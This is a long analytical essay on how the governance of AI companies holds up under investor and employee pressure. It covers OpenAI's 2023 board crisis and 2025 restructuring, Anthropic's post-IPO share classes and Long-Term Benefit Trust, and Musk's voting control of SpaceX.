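Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to give up social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a bidder offers $10 a share above the market price and plans to cut the company's safety work. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She might be willing to pay $50,000 to prevent the harm, but if the chance that her shares decide the outcome is one in 10,000, refusing to sell is worth only $5 to her. She sells, and so do others with the same values. Directors can anticipate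 this and may cut the safety work themselves so that no one has a reason to bid.

Hart and Zingales suggest defences that take power away from shareholders, such as unequal voting rights or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI had adopted a strong version of these defences, but *Amoral Drift* argues that it was guarding against the wrong people. OpenAI had given shares to employees and profit rights to Microsoft because it couldn't afford to pay them fully in cash. The employees and Microsoft became what the chapter calls superstakeholders, parties other than ordinary shareholders with a large stake in the company's future profits. Unlike most shareholders, they could cripple the company by leaving. Altman once told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers, OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed.

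Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat believable. Most people would normally hesitate to leave a company that was about to buy their shares at a high price, but the sale was in doubt and Microsoft was ready to hire them all. Each signature also made staying less attractive, because OpenAI would be worth little to those who remained if its researchers left. By Monday evening, the directors still had the legal right to run the company, but all its staff might be gone by the end of the week.

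The rival explanation is that the board lost through its own mistakes. It gave employees no evidence against Altman, surprised the company's most important partner and went through two interim chief executives in three days. On this view, the employees were reacting to apparent incompetence, and better-prepared directors would have won.

The employees' motives are hard to separate. OpenAI's staff had roughly doubled during 2023, so many signatories had held their shares for only months, and some probably signed out of loyalty or because their colleagues did. But new employees also stood to gain from a rising share price. Murati's signature is more telling because she knew the evidence against Altman, having supplied much of it. It suggests that a fuller explanation would not have persuaded everyone, although by Monday she may simply have thought that only his return could keep the company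 together.

The board could have improved its chances by choosing a permanent successor in advance, preparing a public account of its reasons, and waiting a few weeks for employees to sell their shares to Thrive. But this would have meant telling more people, and if a board consults its main supplier and senior staff before dismissing a popular chief executive, he may well find out before it acts. Sutskever testified that he hid his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

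Both explanations are probably needed, because employees and Microsoft had the power to reverse the decision, and the directors' silence gave them a reason to use it together. Better preparation might have divided the staff, but it wouldn't have reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's servers. The chapter presents its reconstruction as speculation.

The directors also kept their legal power to the end. Nobody could remove them without their agreement, and they used that position to obtain an inquiry, keep D'Angelo on the board and keep Altman off it for several months. In effect, they gave up their seats in return for these terms.

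The chapter's remedies would change how companies pay the people they depend on. Employees could receive more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. But safety is hard to measure, and a researcher whose shares vest in three years has little reason to worry about a danger that may appear in ten. A company could also pay staff with money borrowed on terms that penalise it for abandoning its mission, such as debt that turns into shares if it does. *Amoral Drift* doubts that enough investors would lend on such terms. It also doubts that the outcome in 2023 would have been different if OpenAI had already been a public benefit corporation, which it became in 2025.

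### The plan to remove the nonprofit

In September 2024 reporters learned that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit's board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Investors in the next two funding rounds reportedly obtained the right to ask for their money back if the restructuring failed. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, could both object because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

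In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Both conditionally agreed not to oppose the revised plan, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company OpenAI Group PBC.

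### A fixed stake instead of everything above the cap

The Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake that Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* valued at $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%. The Foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Other investors' returns are no longer capped.

Whether the Foundation gained from this exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors and employees could have collected $2 trillion in total before reaching their caps, and the nonprofit would have received only what was left. The table compares that arrangement with a 26% stake, ignoring the additional shares and any later dilution.

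| Total profits OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | Nothing | $0.52 trillion |
| $2.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation is better off if OpenAI becomes merely one of the world's largest companies. But it gave up the most in the extreme case the founders designed the caps for, in which one company captures much of the world's wealth.

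Altman wrote in a May 2025 letter that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many successful AI companies. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* interpreted the letter as a sign that the caps would go. Altman's argument is weaker than it looks, because if competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, investors will rarely reach a high cap and will lose little by keeping it. Removing the cap matters most if OpenAI does dominate. Caps did complicate fundraising, though, and some early investors may have been close to theirs. Ignoring dilution, shares bought at a $3 billion valuation would have been worth 100 times as much when OpenAI's valuation reached $300 billion.

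The new stake also gives the Foundation more to lose by being cautious. A tax filing valued its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. The nonprofit began that year with about $14 million on hand. If halting a model now cut the share price by 10%, the Foundation's shares would lose about $14 billion in value, more than 300 times the $41 million it gave away in 2025. Under the caps on investors' profits, the nonprofit would have lost little from an ordinary fall in OpenAI's value, because investors had first claim to the profits it was waiting for.

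The nonprofit could once cut Microsoft off by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI, but it also lost most of that power. Under the new agreement, an independent panel must verify any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel verifies AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing capacity, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

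### Who appoints and removes the company's directors?

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which only it holds. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. These powers don't depend on the Foundation's 26% stake. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

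Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original restructuring, notes that the Foundation has the sole right to hire directors but only a "non-exclusive right" to fire them. If other shareholders can also remove directors, they could put pressure on a director who angers them, although they cannot choose the replacement.

The nonprofit can no longer dismiss the chief executive directly, as its board did in 2023. The company now has its own board, and if that board refused to dismiss the chief executive, the nonprofit would have to replace enough directors to change the decision.

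The memorandum also lists decisions that need the Foundation's written approval. They include changing the mission, selling the company or its main assets, and creating new shares that carry a vote on directors, except for some shares issued in acquisitions. The list doesn't include ordinary fundraising, release dates or compute commitments, so a $250 billion cloud contract needs no separate approval. The Foundation can influence spending only through the directors it appoints.

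California's condition has another gap, because the Foundation keeps these powers "so long as" it holds the Class N shares, and its own board may decide to give them up. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission or a loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general could use that time to go to court, but the memorandum doesn't give him a veto.

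### Who can stop a release?

The Foundation's strongest power over development belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to a model or halt its release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the launch. The committee had this authority before the restructuring. The attorneys general insisted that the committee remain part of the nonprofit and that a contract give it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

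Under the memorandum, the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' returns. That is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who may balance the public purpose against profit. But the memorandum doesn't define a safety issue. Releasing a model with known weaknesses clearly qualifies, but signing a contract that will require faster releases for years might not, in which case directors could weigh profit as usual.

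Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all of the board's meetings and must receive the information directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given about safety. This partly answers Toner's complaint that the old board didn't know what was going on, though it doesn't help if executives leave something out of the directors' papers.

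In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. While at OpenAI, he helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback, and he later founded a research group that tests whether models might threaten human control. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Christiano sees a significant risk of a catastrophic loss of control in the near term and does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said he joined because OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it acted well.

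Christiano's appointment makes it harder to claim that the committee has no one willing to object. But he has only one vote, and it is unclear whether the committee has ever ordered a halt. OpenAI announced its 2026 pauses as the company's own decisions, which leaves open whether the committee asked for any of them. Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents by the time Christiano joined.

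### Nine directors on both boards

By October 2026, nine of the 11 members of the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the restructuring. The exceptions were Kolter and Christiano. Altman sits on both boards. When the Foundation recruited two chief executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, it appointed them to both boards at once.

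A majority of the Foundation's board is six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need four of the nine directors who also sit on the company's board to join them to remove a company director or force out the chief executive. Some of those nine would be voting on their own seats.

Delaware required at least two directors, including the committee's chair, to serve only the Foundation by late October 2026. Christiano's appointment met that condition seven weeks before the deadline. California's wording differs slightly, requiring one "current" Foundation director, in addition to Kolter, to serve only on that board. "Current" could mean that someone already on the board in 2025 had to leave the company's board, but the critics accept that a new appointee satisfied the requirement.

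Critics argue that directors cannot put the mission first while also pursuing a higher valuation for the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is arguably a counterexample, but his reinstatement supports Weissman's broader point.

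Overlap also has an advantage. *Amoral Drift* suggests that the 2023 board misjudged employees and Microsoft partly because it was so far removed from the daily business. Directors who also serve the company are less likely to make that mistake. Research on foundation-owned companies, most of it European, finds benefits in some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers, but also finds that these companies do well when the directors feel responsible for the business, almost like owners. OpenAI's nonprofit directors are heavily involved in the company, with little separation between them and its managers.

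Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who qualifies. Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, also runs an AI company called Sierra and has promised to step aside when its interests might overlap with OpenAI's. Each year, directors on both boards must take training from the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers on their duties to the mission.

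### What can the attorneys general enforce?

California's memorandum is a contract with the state, so the attorney general can go to court in San Francisco if OpenAI breaks it. OpenAI cannot end it without his consent. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. He can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine a major change. Employees, customers and the critics who campaigned for these terms are not parties to the memorandum. Delaware secured advance notice of significant governance changes.

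California has shown it is willing to investigate OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face and then, on about 1 October 2026, served the company with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The announcement concerned compliance with California law in general and didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking the restructuring agreement.

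| Power of the nonprofit | Before October 2025 | In late 2026 | Has the nonprofit used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | Directly | Through the company's board | Once, in November 2023; reversed within five days |
| Appoint the company's directors | The nonprofit's board ran the company itself | Sole power | Yes, most recently for Vélez and Vince |
| Remove the company's directors | No separate board | Yes, but not exclusively | No known case |
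| Halt a release | Yes | Yes, through the Safety and Security Committee | Unclear |
| Refuse a sale or a change of mission | Yes | Yes, while it holds the Class N shares | No known case |
| Collect profits above investors' caps | Yes | No; it holds ordinary shares and rights to more | Never reached the stage of paying out |
| End Microsoft's access by declaring AGI | Yes, for AGI itself | Largely gone | Never |

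### The stock listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator. Investors valued the company at $852 billion at the time, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had not decided when to list. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027, or sooner if growth continued, according to Prime's *Разработчик чат-бота ChatGPT OpenAI готов провести IPO в 2027 году* (2026). OpenAI later ruled out a 2026 listing.

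When an interviewer asked in early November whether OpenAI would be ready to go public in 2027, Brockman answered "I think so" but gave no date and did not say the company had decided to list, as Vedomosti's *OpenAI будет готова к IPO в 2027 году* (2026) noted. Business was good enough for OpenAI to choose when to list. Annualised revenue had risen 70% in a single quarter, according to Ryan in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. At the start of December 2026, OpenAI was still private and had not announced a listing date.

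A stock market listing would not by itself let public shareholders vote on directors, because the company needs the Foundation's approval to issue shares with that right. A listing would make the Foundation's shares much easier to sell. Selling most of them would reduce its financial interest in fast growth, and it would keep legal control as long as it held the Class N shares. But employees could also sell at any time, and if the board dismissed the chief executive or halted an important model, it would see the effect on employees' wealth as soon as the market opened.

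## Can Anthropic's founders and trust withstand shareholder pressure?

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT on 19 November 2026, and its directors have since faced daily movements in the share price. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, citing CNBC, reports that the prospectus describes the company's governance as having no direct precedent among public companies. The prospectus also warns buyers that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from theirs, and that the structure makes it harder to force a merger or remove directors.

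### Five classes of shares

Anthropic divided votes and profits among five classes of common stock, which Financial Express describes from the revised prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and investors | General matters, at one vote per share; together 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | Nothing in the ordinary course, with some legal exceptions | Yes |
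| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, always with 50.1% | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |

If a strategic partner sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become voting Class A shares. This dilutes the votes of other Class A holders but leaves the Founder LLC with 50.1% of the vote.

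To stay at 50.1% of the vote, the Class F share has to gain votes whenever the company issues Class A stock. The founders' holdings reported by Financial Express imply about 7.4 billion Class A shares after the offering, so the single Class F share carried about 7.4 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 8.4 billion.

The seven founders also vote as ordinary shareholders. Each has about 3.2% of the Class A stock, or 1.6% of all general votes. Together they have 11.2% of the votes through their own shares, and 61.3% counting the Class F share.

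### How seven founders cast one vote

The members of the Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority's decision applies to the whole share. Four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

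Dario Amodei has less power than a founder who holds a majority alone, because he has to persuade three of the other six founders. One of them is his sister, so together they need only two more. All seven work at the company he runs, and they have stayed together since leaving OpenAI. Their unity makes a deadlock unlikely, but it also makes the other founders a weaker check on him.

According to The Straits Times, a founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". Departures could concentrate power further, since three members could direct the Class F share if five remained, and two could if three remained. The share starts to lose its special power only when two or fewer co-founders or their successors remain, and then only after a transition period. Since successors count, the arrangement could outlast all seven founders.

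Public shareholders would not gain full control even after the Class F share is gone. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, and shareholders will elect one group a year for a three-year term. On a board of seven, they could replace at most three directors at each annual meeting. Hostile shareholders would therefore need two annual meetings to win a majority if the trust had also lost its power to elect directors, and they could not win a majority while the trust still elected four.

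### Suppose every public shareholder wanted a delayed model released

Suppose Anthropic's management holds back a finished model for three months of extra tests and the share price falls by 30%. Every shareholder outside the founding group wants the company to release the model, and one of them puts a resolution to the annual meeting, where the result depends on the founders' votes.

| Who supports the release | Votes for | Votes against |
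|---|---|---|
| Every Class A holder except the seven founders | 38.7% | 61.3% |
| The same holders and three founders | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| The same holders and four founders | 95.2% | 4.8% |

When the fourth founder changes sides, more than half of all votes move at once. If the LLC voted against the release, the public would lose by 49.9% to 50.1% even if every founder joined them by voting his or her own shares for it. Anthropic warns Class A buyers in the prospectus that they cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote". A hostile bidder could not take over by buying Class A shares either, since all of them together carry less than a majority of the votes.

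A shareholder resolution about a product is normally only advice to the directors, so winning the vote would not release the model either. To force a release, shareholders would need to change the board. With the founders' support, they could fill three seats with people who favour release, but the trust's four directors could still outvote them. Unless somebody changed the trust, the board could therefore withhold the model even if every shareholder and founder wanted it released.

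Shareholders may also be able to go to court. The original trust agreement let a group that had held enough stock for long enough sue to enforce the trust's terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post written well before the listing, called the meaning of this right unclear. Shareholders could argue that the trustees had ignored their financial interests, which are among the trust's purposes. But the trustees may also weigh the company's public purpose and the interests of other people it affects, so a breach would be hard to prove.

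Most unhappy shareholders would sell their shares. If that pushed the price 30% below the offering price, each founder would lose about $6 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charitable causes, so about $1.2 billion of that would be money they meant to keep. A founder who cares about those causes would also mind losing the money meant for them.

The trustees have no financial stake, so they would lose nothing if Anthropic's share price fell 30%, but the directors they elect can own shares. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, has 176,050 shares and would lose about $4.4 million. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and Anthropic's lead independent director, would lose less than $250,000 on his own shares, but a charitable fund he established had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering.

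### Who chooses the trustees, and whom have they chosen?

The trust's power depends almost entirely on its four board seats. It has no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a Harvard Law School working paper (Fried and Reiter, 2026), reports that under the charter in force before the listing, the trust received five days' notice of certain major transactions but could not veto them. To replace Amodei as chief executive, the trustees would probably need all four of their directors to agree, because the other three directors owe their seats to the founders. The trust could replace a director who refused, apparently without giving a reason, but it would first need to find someone willing to take the seat and dismiss Amodei.

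The old charter did protect the trust's majority. The company needed the trust's consent to enlarge the board unless the trust elected at least half of the new directors. With four of seven seats, the trust would keep its majority however many seats the company added without its consent.

Anthropic chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then, the serving trustees have chosen new ones for one-year terms, after consulting Anthropic's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei can therefore advise on the choice of the people meant to restrain him, but he cannot veto it. A trustee who wants another term needs the support of the other trustees.

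Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust with five members, but in January 2026 the trust had three: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge; and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. If the trustees decide by majority, two of them could have chosen most of Anthropic's board at that time. Shah was the only original trustee still serving. The other four included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

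Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, has since joined the trust. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Daniela Amodei emphasised his advice instead, saying his judgment would help the company respond to AI's effects on workers and economies. Neither he nor any of the three trustees from January is an AI researcher. They may judge people and institutions well, but they would need expert help to question a model's test results.

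The trust gained its board majority in stages. It could elect one of five directors at first, then two, and then three by May 2027 or once Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Anthropic reached that sum early, but it did not announce a trust-appointed majority until 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined what had become a board of seven. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elected a majority.

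His hesitation is understandable. Fried and Reiter list the trust's four directors that month as Narasimhan, Hastings, the software executive Jay Kreps and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The majority that was supposed to be independent of management therefore depended on her seat. Under the listed company's rules, she and her brother each hold a seat that the founders control, so the trust can give its fourth seat to someone who doesn't run the company.

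### Did the investors' "kill switch" survive?

The 2023 agreement let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's legal designers called this "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders. They wrote that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful and the company needed a firmer commitment. Anthropic did not disclose the percentage. Fried and Reiter call the clause a "kill switch" because investors could presumably use it to remove the trustees and the directors the trustees had appointed.

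It is unclear whether the clause kept that form after the listing. Reuters, Financial Express and Protos all describe the new voting structure without mentioning the clause. The trustees can apparently be overruled, since Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that founders and employees could do so together. The employees' Class E shares are consistent with that conclusion.

The clause was written to protect investors from the trustees, but if it survived and counts general votes, after the listing it would mainly help the founders overrule the trustees. Before the offering, the founders owned roughly an eighth of the company, so outside investors could have removed the trust against the founders' wishes unless the required majority was extremely high. Now no majority is possible without the Founder LLC. The founders start with 61.3% of the votes and would need only another 5.4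 percentage points to reach two-thirds, or 13.7 to reach three-quarters.

If the clause counts all shares equally, including non-voting ones, the strategic partners and other large investors could still decide the outcome. Outsiders could remove the trust without the founders only under this version. Buyers of Anthropic's stock and anyone relying on the trust for safety have good reason to want to know which version applies.

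### Can a mission's guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter think investors need a way to remove people who control a company but answer to nobody. Their main evidence is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever kept control of finance and operations but agreed to let independent directors, who would choose their own successors, protect the brand's "social mission". The two sides settled their disputes in private for about twenty years. Then, in July 2021, the independent directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

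Opponents of the decision organised boycotts, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. An activist investor intervened, Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Ben & Jerry's directors had harmed investors and brought about the sales they opposed. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble", and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

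Their second example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors nearly wiped out the investors and may also have made the company less safe, because some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors.

Most critics expect trustees like Anthropic's to do too little for the mission, because founders, investors and employees with shares all push for profit. Fried and Reiter argue that trustees can also do too much. A company can tie managers' pay to profits, which it can measure, but it cannot tie trustees' pay to how much they benefit humanity. If the trustees misjudge what the mission requires, they won't lose pay or be voted out.

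Two failures are a small sample, and neither is clear evidence. Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 after it tried to buy the consumer-health business of the drug company GSK, so the boycott cannot explain the whole loss. The later inquiry at OpenAI found that the directors did not remove Altman over product safety, so their failure is weak evidence about guardians who put safety above profit. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

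Older companies controlled by trusts or foundations offer little reassurance that Anthropic can withstand shareholder pressure. The Hershey Trust uses income from the chocolate company to support a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for medical research with money from its drug company. Each needs its company to make money, so its mission seldom conflicts with investors' interests. Anthropic's trustees may have to choose between the company's mission and its investors' interests.

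Fried and Reiter expect investors to use the kill switch only against unreasonable trustees. If humanity were really in danger, they argue, most shareholders would not object to caution, and the rest would fear public anger or government intervention. That is plausible when the danger is obvious. But in a dispute over a delayed model, the test results would more likely be ambiguous, and shareholders losing money every week would have a strong reason to conclude that the model was harmless. Fried and Reiter concede that the clause makes trustees more likely to do too little. Fortune (2026) notes that they consider Anthropic the better governance model but do not believe it has solved the underlying conflict.

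They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do society much good, because rivals will rush to take up any profitable project that a guarded company abandons. The trustees would face this problem even if nobody tried to remove them.

### Pressure that doesn't need votes

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, is sceptical for a different reason. He argues that whoever provides a company's money, computing capacity or expertise can influence it without holding any votes. Even trustees who care only about the public may give way if they think the company will otherwise fail and leave the field to someone worse.

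Google and Amazon could not use their Class N shares to demand the release of the delayed model in the example above. But Anthropic trains its models in their data centres, and it must pay for the compute it has committed to buy whether or not it releases anything. Employees could leave if their shares kept losing value. The trustees can ignore an angry shareholder more easily than a warning that the company is losing the people and compute it needs for its safety research.

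Weiss also distinguishes a conflict of interest from a lack of competence. A company may release a dangerous product because its managers want the money, or because they failed to see the danger. Trustees without a financial stake may help with the first problem, but they know less than the founders about the technology and so may be worse at recognising danger. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in the Trump White House. Both have run large organisations, but neither is an AI specialist. Weiss's argument implies that they need their own access to test results and to researchers willing to disagree with management.

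His last objection is that an unusual structure may scare away investors and talented people. So far that has not happened at Anthropic, where investors ordered far more stock than was on offer despite the warning in the filing that the company might put other aims ahead of their returns.

The filing also gives examples of profits that Anthropic says it has given up. It chose not to build image and video generators, which it calls commercially attractive, to save computing for research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills. Both choices also helped the business. When computing is scarce, skipping image generation leaves more for the products Anthropic sells, and the limited release protected the company from blame for cyberattacks.

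Investors may have ignored the warning because they expected few such sacrifices. If they saw a 10% chance that the trust would hold back the company enough to cut its value by two-thirds, they should have paid about 7% less for the shares. Nobody could detect a discount of that size in a share price as volatile as Anthropic's was in its first week. The successful IPO therefore shows that Anthropic could raise money despite the trust, but not whether investors expect the trust to restrain the company.

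### Have the founders taken too much power?

Protos complains that even seven people would be a worryingly small group to control Anthropic, and that the public has to take their suitability on faith. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, published before the filing, left open whether investors would accept that the company's mission justified the shares. It also noted that Amodei had admitted that AI companies do not always keep their promises.

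The timing supports the critics. The trust dates from 2023, but the Founder LLC had no shares until the public offering, which gave Anthropic's founders a voting majority for the first time.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their decision to hold back the first Claude model in 2022 gives that description some support. Power is also less concentrated at Anthropic than at a company with one controlling founder, and the trust still elects most of the board. But the company is describing its own founders, and it warns in the same prospectus that their interests may differ from other shareholders'.

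A better defence is that the trust might not survive without the founders. The trust's four directors could ordinarily protect a cautious decision from public shareholders, but shareholders might vote to sell the company or, if the old clause is still in force, to change the trust. The Class F share lets the founders block such votes. But Anthropic gave the founders more power than this required, because it could instead have given the 50.1% to the trust, or required both the trust and the founders to approve any use of it.

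It also silenced shareholders who might want more caution. Reuters mentions Meta, which for years resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise issues such as children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. If Anthropic's founders became less careful, investors worried about lawsuits or a catastrophe would have no more votes than those who wanted faster growth.

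### What if the founders are the ones in a hurry?

Suppose a rival launches a better model, and the founders want to respond by releasing one that the trustees would consider too dangerous. Public shareholders would probably support the founders. The trustees would first have to find out about the danger, most likely from the board's safety committee, which depends largely on what management tells it. If all four of the trustees' directors voted against the release, they would outvote the founders' three and could order the company to wait, but they would need all four votes.

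The founders could respond in ways that public shareholders cannot. If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, they could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Employees who owned stock would have a financial reason to agree, but those who had the same fears as the trustees could refuse. The founders could also threaten to leave and take researchers with them, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. But a founder who quits can lose membership in the LLC.

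The directors could dismiss Amodei, but he might keep part of his power. The reported grounds for losing a place in the LLC include removal for cause, but not dismissal over an honest disagreement about safety. If he remained a member, he could still help direct 50.1% of the votes and elect three of the seven directors, possibly including himself. Altman had no such votes when OpenAI's board dismissed him, and he still returned within five days. Anthropic's trustees have not publicly removed a director or challenged a founder.

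## What changes when one founder controls the votes?

At Anthropic, four of the seven founders have to agree before they can use their majority of the votes, while Elon Musk needs nobody else's agreement at SpaceX. SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026 and listed its shares on 12 June. According to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), public investors paid $135 for a Class A share, which has one vote. Musk's Class B shares have ten votes each, and SpaceX may issue new ones only to him, his family and certain related entities.

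### How many votes does Musk have?

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists 5.219 billion Class B shares and 0.849 billion Class A shares for Musk, which together carry 53.04 billion votes. That is 82.3% of the 64.42 billion votes that all shareholders had after the offering. The total includes the optional shares that SpaceX later announced the underwriters had bought.

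Other published figures differ because they count different shares.

| Published figure | What it counts | Musk's votes out of all votes (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | Only shares he had already earned, before the IPO | 40.0 of 50.8 |
| 83.8% | Only his Class B shares, before the IPO, including 350 million he could buy with options | 55.7 of 66.5 |
| 85.1% | All his shares and those options, before the IPO | 56.5 of 66.5 |
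| 84.4% | All his shares and those options, after the IPO | 56.5 of 67.0 |
| 82.4% | All his shares but no options, after the IPO | 53.0 of 64.3 |

The sources for the 79% and 83.8% figures gave no share counts, so the table's descriptions are the closest match. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), in *Letter to SpaceX re*, took the 79% from press reports. They run or oversee public pension funds in New York and California.

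The 79% figure excludes 1.3 billion Class B shares that Musk has not earned but may already vote. According to the press reports that Levine and colleagues cite, he earns most of them only if SpaceX reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and a million people live on Mars. The rest depend on other valuation targets and on data centres in space, which gives him a personal reason to expand computing capacity. A fifth of all SpaceX votes come from shares he may never earn, though he would have about 78% of the votes without them.

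Musk owns about 46% of SpaceX, or 40% without the shares he has not yet earned, but he could keep control with much less. A Class B share normally becomes a one-vote Class A share when its owner sells it. If the other Class B holders kept their 477 million shares, Musk could cut his stake to about 12% of the company and still outvote everyone else combined. Class B holders alone also elect 51% of the directors, so he could still choose most of the board with slightly more than 3.6% of the company.

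Issuing new shares to raise money or buy companies barely weakens Musk's control of SpaceX. In April 2026 SpaceX got the right to buy Cursor, which makes AI coding software, for $60 billion in new Class A shares. At the IPO price, the purchase would lower Musk's share of the votes by about half a percentage point. SpaceX could issue roughly $5.6 trillion of Class A stock at that price before he lost his overall voting majority.

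### Who can dismiss him?

Directors can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Under SpaceX's charter, however, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he has 91.6% of those votes.

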